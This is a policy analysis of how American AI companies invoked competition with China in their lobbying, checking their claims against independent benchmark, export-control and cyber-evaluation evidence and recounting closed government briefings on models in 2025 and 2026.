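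OpenAI also wanted financial help. Lehane supported tax credits, loans, a sovereign wealth fund, and government guarantees and commitments to buy computing power. He warned that hundreds of billions of dollars were waiting for AI projects and would go to ones backed by the Chinese Communist Party if the United States did not move fast. But if investors already have that much money ready, it isn't obvious why they need taxpayers to share the risk. Lehane argued more convincingly that data centers cost so much that newcomers have trouble competing with the giant cloud companies. OpenAI was one of those newcomers, so the help would have strengthened it against Google at least as much as against China. Lehane could also point out that the administration had proposed these measures itself.

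Two of OpenAI's other requests would follow more directly from a real race. One was for "AI Economic Zones", where the government would issue permits faster. Lehane suggested exempting projects there from review under the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. His example was "a national security waiver given the global competition for AI leadership". The other was for the government to use the Defense Production Act, an early Cold War law, to put data centers' orders for gas turbines, transformers and switchgear ahead of other orders.

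OpenAI justified both the priority orders and the waivers as ways to move faster, and speed matters a lot if electricity is holding American AI back while China catches up. But a priority order does not increase the supply of turbines, so another buyer has to wait, perhaps a utility that serves ordinary households. A waiver leaves the neighbors with any harm a review would have found. Even if the threat justifies moving faster, it does not settle who should bear the delays and harm.

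The companies also wanted to sell more AI to the government. Lehane cited China's targets for using AI in its public administration and military. He proposed quicker security approval for AI tools and suggested that one criterion could be whether a company has its own model in the top 20 on a recognized test. That criterion would have favored OpenAI over smaller firms that build on other companies' models. Anthropic proposed AI assistance for every federal task that involves text, images, audio or video.

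Google used a national security warning against domestic competitors. It wrote that many older technologies in government systems pose an unacceptable security risk and cost taxpayers more, and it urged officials to buy from several cloud providers. Google didn't name any competitors, but Microsoft is one of its main rivals for this business.

### Chips, Chinese models and open models

The companies disagreed most about export rules. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced chips many of them could buy. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers, move more countries into the top one, and abolish the caps on computing power there. Anthropic wanted tighter limits. It thought smugglers could exploit a provision that let buyers in a middle-tier country order just under 1,700 of Nvidia's H100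 chips, worth about $40 million, without review. It also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with the US government before they hosted data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. Google wanted a lighter burden on cloud providers.

The companies recommended different policies in response to the same threat from China, and their businesses help explain why. Google sells cloud computing around the world. Lehane recommended looking at foreign countries through "a commercial growth lens" and sorted them using two marketing terms, total addressable market and serviceable addressable market.

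Anthropic's request to restrict exports of the H20 is the one that most directly addresses the threat described. Nvidia introduced the chip in 2024 for sale to China, and export controls did not yet cover it. Anthropic explained that the H20 is worse than the H100 for the first stage of training but excels at generating text, which matters for reinforcement learning, where a model produces many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. If Chinese developers are close behind, denying them such a chip is an obvious way to slow them down. It would also hold back Anthropic's competitors at little cost to Anthropic, since Nvidia would lose the sales.

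OpenAI also wanted to limit the use of Chinese models. Under its proposal, security rules for data centers in top-tier countries could ban Huawei's chips, along with Chinese models that violate users' privacy and create security risks. Lehane argued that Beijing could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models, and that Chinese law requires the company to hand over user data. The data concern applies to people who use DeepSeek's app or website, but a business that downloads R1 and runs it on its own servers need not send DeepSeek anything. Manipulation could affect a downloaded model too and is hard to detect, which supports some restriction, at least in sensitive systems. A ban would also have removed a free alternative to OpenAI's paid products.

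Meta was mainly concerned that the government might restrict open models, which anyone can download and adapt. It called them essential for winning the race against China. In a passage that Platformer quoted, Meta wrote that export controls on open models "would take the U.S. out of that race" and let companies like DeepSeek set the standard on which the world builds.

Others had already drawn the opposite conclusion from the same threat. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some affiliated with the military, had used one of Meta's Llama models. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded that Congress needed to pass the ENFORCE Act to keep American AI out of China's hands. CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024) said the bill could have stopped American developers from releasing open models. The Foundation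 for American Innovation, a think tank that criticized Meta's position, wrote that the company was lobbying against the bill. In response to the Reuters report, Meta said that one outdated model was irrelevant when China was investing more than $1 trillion to surpass the United States (Fortune, 2024).

R1 strengthened Meta's side of this argument. If Chinese developers can make good open models themselves, a ban on American ones takes less away from them and leaves users elsewhere with fewer alternatives to Chinese models. This does not mean that the alternative has to be Meta's, or that every American model is safe to release. Google did not discuss open models in its submission.

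### Old requests, new reasons

Platformer accused OpenAI and Meta of using DeepSeek to justify policies they had sought before anyone had heard of the company. OpenAI's own submission confirms much of the accusation against it. Lehane wrote that the proposals came from OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, except for those on copyright, which updated it. OpenAI published the Blueprint on 13 January 2025, a week before DeepSeek released R1.

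Meta's requests went back even further. In March 2024 Meta (2024) was already promoting open models to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department. It argued that limits on open releases would let other countries take the lead, according to The Decoder. By May 2024 Meta was meeting the US Copyright Office about the office's inquiry into AI and copyright, according to a letter Meta wrote afterward (Meta, 2024). *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Meta, 2024), published that November, argued that the democratic world needed American open models to succeed over Chinese ones, and DeepSeek's R1 later gave Meta a better example to support that argument.

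Anthropic did something similar with its requests for more oversight. It already had its testing agreement and had called for targeted regulation in October 2024, so R1 was a new example for an existing position in its case too. Platformer compared Anthropic's framing of AI risks as national security issues to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter. The accusation doesn't apply to Google, because none of its requests relied on DeepSeek.

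R1 did not cause requests that were made before its release, but the companies may still have believed what they wrote. Meta had said in November 2024 that Chinese companies were releasing open models at least as fast as American ones. R1 appeared about 11 weeks later, and Meta was entitled to mention it. The accusation is more serious when the new event has little to do with the old request. R1 showed that a Chinese company could give away a very good model, which bears directly on the case for free American models. It was much weaker evidence about copyright, because nobody had shown that DeepSeek owed its success to books and articles that American companies could not use.

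Meta kept arguing for openness after its best product no longer depended on it. By July 2026 its newest flagship model, Muse Spark, was closed, yet a Meta executive was still publicly making the case for openness (The Next Web, 2026). The next month Meta released open models again, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, criticized American restrictions that benefit foreign labs, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026). This counts slightly in the company's favor, although it may only have wanted to keep its options open.

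### Requests that would cost the company something

Few of the requests in the submissions would cost the companies money, and self-interest is a poor explanation for those that would. OpenAI proposed that the government require AI companies to give public universities "meaningful amounts" of computing power, but did not name an amount. Google asked the government to keep its restrictions on how agencies use AI for national security, which could limit some of Google's sales. None of the Meta requests that Platformer and PYMNTS described would have cost Meta anything.

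Anthropic supported mandatory testing, while OpenAI and Google both wanted testing to remain voluntary. Anthropic also called for new security standards for the computers that train AI models, and for companies to tell the government more about how they develop, test and protect their models. Still, officials had some reason to give Anthropic's position slightly less weight. It was already testing its models for these risks and had worked with the American and British AI institutes to do so, so a legal requirement would have cost it less than a competitor starting from nothing. The requirement would also have applied only if the government found evidence of critical risks.

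Anthropic also asked for neither fair use nor preemption, though both would have served its interests. Like OpenAI, it had trained its models on huge amounts of other people's writing, and it faced the same state legislatures. Perhaps it disagreed with its competitors about these policies, or preferred to use its influence on chips and testing. It also risked little by staying silent, because any relief that OpenAI, Google and Meta won would probably have covered Anthropic too.

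## How the companies' claims about China compare with independent evidence

Outsiders can check many of the companies' claims about China because Chinese developers let anyone download many of their best models. In the table, "supported" means independent evidence matches the claim, "selective" means the claim is roughly true but omits facts that would weaken the company's request, and "unsupported" means there is no public evidence for the claim.

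| Claim | What the company wanted | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The American lead is small and shrinking (OpenAI, 2025) | Lighter regulation, fair use, help with data centers | Selective |
| Chinese labs copy American models on a large scale (OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026) | Penalties for distillation | Supported |
| Copying and smuggled chips keep those labs close (Anthropic, 2026) | Tighter export controls | Not checkable so far |
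| Acting now could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months (Anthropic, 2026) | Tighter export controls | Not checkable before 2028 |
| China is building far more power capacity (OpenAI, 2025) | 100 new gigawatts a year | Selective |
| Chinese models have weak safeguards (Anthropic, 2025 and 2026) | Government testing, export controls | Supported |
| The Chinese state controls DeepSeek (OpenAI, 2025) | Limits on Chinese models | Unsupported |
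| Beijing is determined to overtake America by 2030 (OpenAI, 2025) | The whole of its program | Selective |

### How to measure a gap in months

To measure the American lead, an evaluator combines each model's results on many tests into a single score, then works out how long ago American models reached the best Chinese model's current score.

CAISI (2026) estimated the ability of DeepSeek's V4 Pro using item response theory, a method from school exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function. The chance is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty and rises toward 100 percent as ability exceeds difficulty by more. CAISI fitted these numbers to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. On its scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task.

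V4 scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. With that gap, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving. CAISI then drew trend lines through the scores of the best American and Chinese models by release date, and the Chinese line ran about eight months behind. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

Other measurements of V4 produced smaller gaps. DeepSeek's own technical paper conceded a lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared hacking skills only, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

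| How V4 was measured | Lag behind American models |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, as CAISI read them | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek's own summary | 3 to 6 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated attack on a company network | More than 7 months |
| CAISI's full set of benchmarks | About 8 months |

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, V4 scored 90 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. V4 also beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests. But on ARC-AGI-2, whose abstract puzzles are mostly secret, V4 scored 46 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 63. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, so results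 on secret tests are more reliable. Public tests also become too easy to separate the best models.

CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not drop the ones on which V4 did well. Its result still depends on its weighting, which is equal across five fields and across the benchmarks within each field. If CAISI had calculated the result from only the nine benchmarks it reported for V4, the three on which V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by the most would have carried half the weight. CAISI also belongs to a government that wants American AI to dominate, which may be a reason to doubt its finding that America is well ahead. But that finding was inconvenient for companies that were raising alarm about China.

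Converting scores into dates causes further disagreement. On an index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. That was higher than GPT-5, the leading American model in August 2025, but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November. K2.6 was therefore five months behind counting from Gemini 3 Pro, the first American model to beat its score, and eight months behind counting from GPT-5. The index's margins of error are wide enough to cover both estimates.

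Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the index. But Epoch AI also reports that the best models have recently improved by about 14 points a year, and at that rate an eight-point gain would take about seven months. Both figures are valid because progress comes in jumps. Soon after a new American release, a model can be far behind in ability even if its score would have led the field a few months earlier.

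Percentages are even harder to interpret. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported in April that the index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). A 3 percent difference could represent two weeks of progress or a year, depending on how fast scores on the test are rising.

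### Whether the gap was narrowing

OpenAI's claim of a small and shrinking lead was a reasonable description of January 2025. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek's R1 scored a little higher than OpenAI's o1-mini, then four months old, and a little lower than o1, then one month old. This was unusually close, since Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

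The gap then grew for most of the year. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and by mid-December no Chinese model in Epoch AI's table had matched o3's score. OpenAI could not have known the gap would grow, but it had inferred from a single model that the gap was shrinking.

Chinese developers gained ground again in 2026, at least in hacking. AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did as well on short hacking tasks as American models released four months earlier. AISI warned that these results did not show whether Chinese developers could repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

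After Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, some analysts concluded that the gap between Chinese and US models had almost closed. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that K3 beat Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, and trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, was titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". scaling01's newsletter *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* says that Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only 37 days before K3, and questions whether the benchmarks should be taken at face value. In another newsletter, *On Kimi K3*, thezvi thought K3 was at least four months behind, and probably six, because it did better on benchmarks than in practical use.

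A week after K3's launch, British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models took full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 was still better than any earlier open-weight model, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

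These results contradict the claim that China had caught up in hacking, but they offer little evidence about writing, science or ordinary programming. UK AISI and CAISI also called the results preliminary, because K3's overall hacking score came from a single benchmark. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* noted that Chinese models had improved steadily at hacking since early 2025 but had stayed behind American ones throughout.

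All of these comparisons date models from their public release, which understates the American lead when American companies hold models back. Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview in April, about three months before K3 appeared. Counting from April instead of from the launch of Fable, the public version of Mythos Preview, would more than double K3's apparent lag. Chinese companies may be holding models back too.

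In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. But by late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, problems with Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. The evidence since 2023 fits a lag that fluctuates around six months better than it fits a steadily narrowing one.

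### Copying American models

In February 2026 the companies offered an explanation for why Chinese labs had stayed so close. OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek was distilling its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini, according to Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is a common and legitimate way for a company to make smaller versions of its own models, but complained that these labs had broken its terms of service and its ban on use from China.

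The evidence came from the companies' own logs, which outsiders cannot inspect. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA backed the accusation in an advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that the advisory listed the American models each firm had targeted. The advisory described millions of requests since late 2024, according to CyberInsider, a security news site. The agencies probably relied in part on the same logs, so their advisory is not fully independent of the companies' claims. But they also have their own intelligence sources, and their willingness to name the firms in public is good evidence that the copying took place.

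The more important question for policy is how much distillation helped Chinese labs. The agencies called it a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI, but they inferred this from the scale of the campaigns, according to CyberScoop. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) pointed out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measured how much Chinese AI depended on copying. Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) urged policymakers to find out before restricting access to models. Analysts interviewed for Osmonbekov's *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (2026) also credited Chinese labs with using their limited computing power more efficiently.

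DeepSeek told reviewers at the journal *Nature*, which published its paper on R1 in 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It accepted that the web pages used to train R1's underlying model contained some text written by AI. This reply covers only R1 and predates most of the activity that Anthropic and the agencies described.

Even White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in an April memo that models copied through distillation lack the full abilities of the originals, though they can be sold for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quoted Kratsios as expecting such models to become less reliable as American companies got better at blocking distillation. If he is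 right, distillation can help a lab stay close behind the leaders but gives it no obvious way to overtake them.

The crackdown on distillation might eventually show how much it matters. If American companies shut the Chinese labs out and the labs then fall further behind, Anthropic's explanation will look more plausible. But if Washington tightens chip controls at the same time, as Anthropic also wants, nobody will be able to tell which measure caused the change.

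### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) builds a larger argument on this explanation. It argues that Chinese labs have talented researchers but too few chips, and that they stay close to American labs by distilling American models, smuggling chips and renting computers abroad. It describes two possible futures. In one, the US government closes these routes and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, it does not, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

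In the paper, Anthropic asked the government to tighten and enforce export controls, including on foreign data centers and chipmaking equipment. It also asked for action against distillation, such as a law stating clearly that it is illegal, and for continued support for selling American AI abroad. According to Sokhansanj, Anthropic published the paper while Trump was visiting China, when officials were likely to be thinking about these questions.

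Anthropic put the current American lead at "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. Thirteen days earlier, CAISI, a U.S. government agency, had published an estimate of eight months. The two figures are compatible, and CAISI's was only one of several estimates. But Anthropic quoted CAISI elsewhere in the paper for a precise figure on how easily DeepSeek's safeguards could be defeated. Omitting the agency's estimate of the lead made it look less secure than CAISI had found it to be.

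The bad scenario, in which Chinese models are "only a few months behind", would also have looked familiar to anyone reading the paper in 2026. Anthropic's introduction was more dramatic and described Chinese companies "catching up to the frontier and even overtaking America", but the detailed scenario mentions only Chinese labs approaching parity. Officials who read just the first page would have come away with a more frightening forecast than the detailed scenario supports.

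Nobody can check the promised lead of 12 to 24 months before 2028, but past gaps offer a rough guide. The largest gap Epoch AI has measured since 2023 was 14 months, so a 12-month lead would nearly match the record and a 24-month lead would far exceed it. Such a lead is still possible if computing power matters as much as Anthropic believes. The paper cites one estimate that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It cites another that stricter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry.

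There is evidence of smuggling and other ways around the controls. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. This was apparently legal because the controls cover chip sales but not remote use. The House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill when Anthropic wrote.

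Anthropic treated Chinese statements about the controls unevenly. It accepted executives' claims that a chip shortage was holding them back, but when officials and state media called the controls futile, it suggested that they were trying to influence Washington. That suspicion is fair, but the executives had interests too. A company that wants permission to import Nvidia chips, or more money from investors, has good reason to emphasize its shortage.

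### Electricity

OpenAI instead emphasized a shortage of electricity. In October 2025 it wrote to the White House that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with 51 in the United States. It called the difference an "electron gap" and asked the government to work with companies to build 100 gigawatts a year.

The Chinese figure agrees with Beijing's official statistics. However, it measures how much the new plants could generate at full power, and more than four-fifths of that capacity was solar and wind, which rarely run at full power. Most of the new American capacity was solar and batteries, so the American figure needs the same adjustment, and the ratio of roughly eight to one is a fair indication of which country builds more. Data centers use only a small part of China's electricity, so the ratio is much weaker evidence about AI.

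Electricity also isn't what limits Chinese developers. Anthropic lists abundant, cheap energy among China's strengths but concludes that Chinese labs cannot keep up without more chips. The website *US vs China* cites a dataset that found the equivalent of 850,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States and 110,000 in China, though the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's large AI computing clusters. The site adds that a lack of power constrains American growth more than Chinese growth.

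OpenAI had a good case for building more power plants regardless of how many China built. The comparison with China added urgency to the request but little information about which country would have the better AI. OpenAI's letter described the race in terms of electricity and Anthropic's paper in terms of chips, in each case the input the company most wanted the government to act on.

### Safeguards and open models

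Independent tests strongly support Anthropic's March 2025 warning about R1's weak safeguards. CAISI later tested a newer version of R1 with a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals. The model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models, according to figures Anthropic cited in 2026.

Newer Chinese models had similar weaknesses. AISI reported that V4 sometimes refused hacking tasks but complied when the testers tried again a few times. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write attack software. The American models in that test had their safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities, so the test did not compare the two countries' safeguards.

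Anthropic had acknowledged that R1's willingness to answer dangerous questions did not mean it could answer them well. By July 2026, K3 could attack a small simulated network with weak security on its own, though the network had no defenders and K3 usually failed to complete the attack. Anthropic's warning has therefore become more serious since the company first gave it.

Part of the risk comes from releasing model weights openly and would exist even if China had no AI industry. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, though stronger refusals would still make casual misuse harder. The developer also cannot monitor users or withdraw the model. OpenAI and Google have released open-weight models too, so a policy aimed only at Chinese developers would leave this risk in place.

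Anthropic was less accurate about where Chinese developers were heading. It wrote in its May paper that they seemed to be moving away from open models and keeping their best work private. Within ten weeks, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 openly and Moonshot announced that it would do the same with K3, its largest model. Alibaba was selling access to some of its newest models without releasing them, so Anthropic's description fit Alibaba better than the industry as a whole.

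American companies also have a commercial reason to worry about these models, because they are cheaper to use. AISI spent about $85 on each attempt at its network attack with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. An attempt of the same length would have cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 at the developers' advertised prices. CAISI also found V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

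### State control of DeepSeek

OpenAI's March 2025 submission called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". "State-controlled" is a much stronger claim than OpenAI's point about the powers Chinese law gives Beijing over companies. Many governments have some such power over companies on their territory, though Chinese companies have far less chance of resisting it in court.

Public evidence supports several weaker claims. Anthropic wrote that the Chinese military was buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles. According to CyberInsider, the September 2026 advisory said that the six companies had probably distilled American models with the Chinese government's awareness. But a military can use a freely downloadable model without its developer's help, as Chinese researchers did with Meta's Llama, and the Chinese government could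 have known about the distillation without ordering it.

To show that the Chinese government controls DeepSeek, OpenAI would have needed evidence that officials chose the company's managers, directed its research or decided which models it released. OpenAI offered none, and DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund. The government may well have more influence than the public record shows, especially since R1 made the company famous. OpenAI could have justified caution about using DeepSeek in sensitive systems without claiming state control.

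### What Beijing wants

OpenAI also told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The date comes from China's 2017 AI plan, which set the goal of becoming the world's main center of AI innovation by that year. But the government wrote the plan five years before ChatGPT, and the plan covers the whole field, from basic research to industry, rather than describing a contest to build one decisive system.

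More recent plans focus on using AI. The AI Plus Initiative, which the government set out in August 2025, aims for more than 90 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030. The party's proposals for the five-year plan that began in 2026 called for carrying out the initiative in full and seizing the high ground in industrial uses of AI. Although this language is competitive, the goal is to improve factories, hospitals and public services.

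Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told the House committee on China in April 2026 that policymakers in Beijing were not trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a system that matches people at most intellectual work. He said they treat AI as a general-purpose technology that will improve many industries. JPMorganChase's research center drew a similar distinction in a report that described America as betting on having the most capable models and China as betting on spreading AI widely through its economy.

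Anthropic disagrees, at least in part. It wrote that the party was highly motivated to make China the leading AI power, citing tens of billions of dollars in state spending and military strategists who hope AI will help China surpass American forces. Chan also told the committee that China's military and security agencies had long wanted AI for attack as well as defense. Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions than the government's plans suggest. DeepSeek's founder has called AGI the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive has spoken of going beyond AGI.

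Both views can be right, because a government can care most about adoption while its companies pursue the most capable models. OpenAI merged the two in its sentence by giving officials a date from a government plan and letting them assume the plan was about the kind of AI OpenAI builds.

Chip controls can slow a company that is training a very large model, but a factory can improve its production line with a year-old model. If Beijing mainly wants adoption, a long American lead in the best models would not stop it from getting much of what it wants. It is also unclear whether China is ahead in adoption. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites conflicting figures. A 2024 survey found that 83 percent of Chinese organizations used generative AI, compared with 65 percent of American ones. In November 2025, however, Microsoft estimated that 15.4 percent of working-age people used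 AI in China, compared with 26.3 percent in the United States.

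## What is known about closed briefings

Few people who attended a closed briefing have told outsiders what a company said there. Apart from one account of meetings in 2017, the documented cases date from April to September 2026. Most concern what a company's own models could do, and reporters learned little of what the companies told officials about China.

### The "AGI Manhattan Project"

In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. This account comes from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which cites the New Yorker. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

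If the account is right, Altman attached a very large request to a threat assessment that no public evidence supports. The Chinese government published an ambitious AI plan that year, but Transformer points out that the government has made no concerted move to centralize the country's computing power, a step that a large state project to build AGI would need. Altman may have had other grounds for the claim. The article contains no reply from OpenAI, and it discloses that Transformer's main funder once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

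The episode is stronger evidence that the briefing was slanted than that it influenced the government. At least one listener came to distrust the claim, and OpenAI later raised billions from investors, including $13 billion from Microsoft.

### Anthropic and Mythos, April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. An unnamed company official told Bloomberg that Anthropic had already briefed senior government officials on the model's full offensive and defensive capabilities, according to the Bloomberg report carried by the Miami Herald, *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*. Those briefed included staff from CAISI and from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Jack Clark confirmed the administration had been told about the model.

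Anthropic's public announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives some idea of what the officials heard. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic published technical details of some flaws that developers had already fixed. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can recover the document from the code, but changing a single word of the document would change the code, so once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can confirm that it had them in April.

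Anthropic then connected the flaws to the race narrative, writing that these capabilities were another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", and that governments had to help maintain it. The argument is reasonable, because a lead would give defenders time to fix software before hostile states had similar models. However, Anthropic was already making the same argument for export controls, and the evidence about software flaws does not show how large a lead defenders need.

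On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met Wall Street leaders in Washington and urged them to use Mythos to look for weaknesses in their systems. They would have had trouble arranging that meeting if they had first heard of the model that morning, so this is the best evidence so far that a closed briefing changed what officials did. Their advice was sensible, since banks that tried the model could see whether it found anything. But they were also endorsing a product that Anthropic planned to charge for once it had given away up to $100 million in free use.

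Anthropic had another reason to want support in the administration. The Pentagon had declared it a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, and the company had argued in court that the government's ban could cost it billions. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) quoted an administration official who accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and of using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government", and who said it was working. A second official said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's models, citing the Energy Department's worries about Chinese attacks on the power grid.

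Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, on 17 April. A Trump adviser told Axios that Wiles would hear Amodei out and work out which complaints on both sides were nonsense (*Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*, 2026). Afterwards, Anthropic listed "America's lead in the AI race" among the topics discussed. The White House statement quoted in the same article mentioned collaboration, innovation and safety, but not a race.

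The official who accused Anthropic of using fear tactics was questioning its motive and did not dispute that Mythos could find serious flaws. The official also said the government had a responsibility to evaluate every model.

Any support the warning won Anthropic did not protect it for long. The Commerce Department's order of 12 June, a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a license before any foreigner, even an Anthropic employee, could use Mythos or Fable, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Officials feared that users could get around the models' safeguards. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic made changes.

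### OpenAI and GPT-5.6, June 2026

Altman visited Washington in early June to argue against requiring developers to get approval for new models. He also planned to ask Congress for more money for the Commerce Department's testing, according to ARY News' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). Within three weeks, OpenAI was waiting for something very close to such an approval.

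After OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to release the model only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The article's single unnamed source said officials had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. When Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June, Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

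OpenAI confirmed in its launch announcement that it had previewed the model for the government and was limiting access at the government's request. It also argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including those who defend computer networks.

CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, after about two weeks of limited access. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the launch, but a White House official denied that any permission was "required or granted" (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). Altman said that OpenAI made "many changes" during the negotiations (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*, 2026). The White House's account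 would be easier to accept if OpenAI had made those changes voluntarily and without fear of a ban like the one on Fable.

These two episodes count against the idea that companies brief officials only to get favors. OpenAI faced a delay after revealing a capability, and Anthropic couldn't sell its best models for more than two weeks. Both companies may have expected a better reception, though.

By July, the episodes had also shown both companies that officials could hold back a model they considered dangerous. This gives a company that wants to launch soon a reason to play down its model's capabilities, even while it exaggerates China's. Officials who listen only for exaggeration could miss the understatement.

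### Altman's visit in July

Altman returned on 29 and 30 July to preview OpenAI's next model, Astra. Before the visit, The Next Web's *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (2026) relayed an Axios report that he would push for speedy approval. Semafor reported he was due to meet Bessent and Lutnick. Afterward, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) confirmed that Astra's capabilities had been his main topic with the administration.

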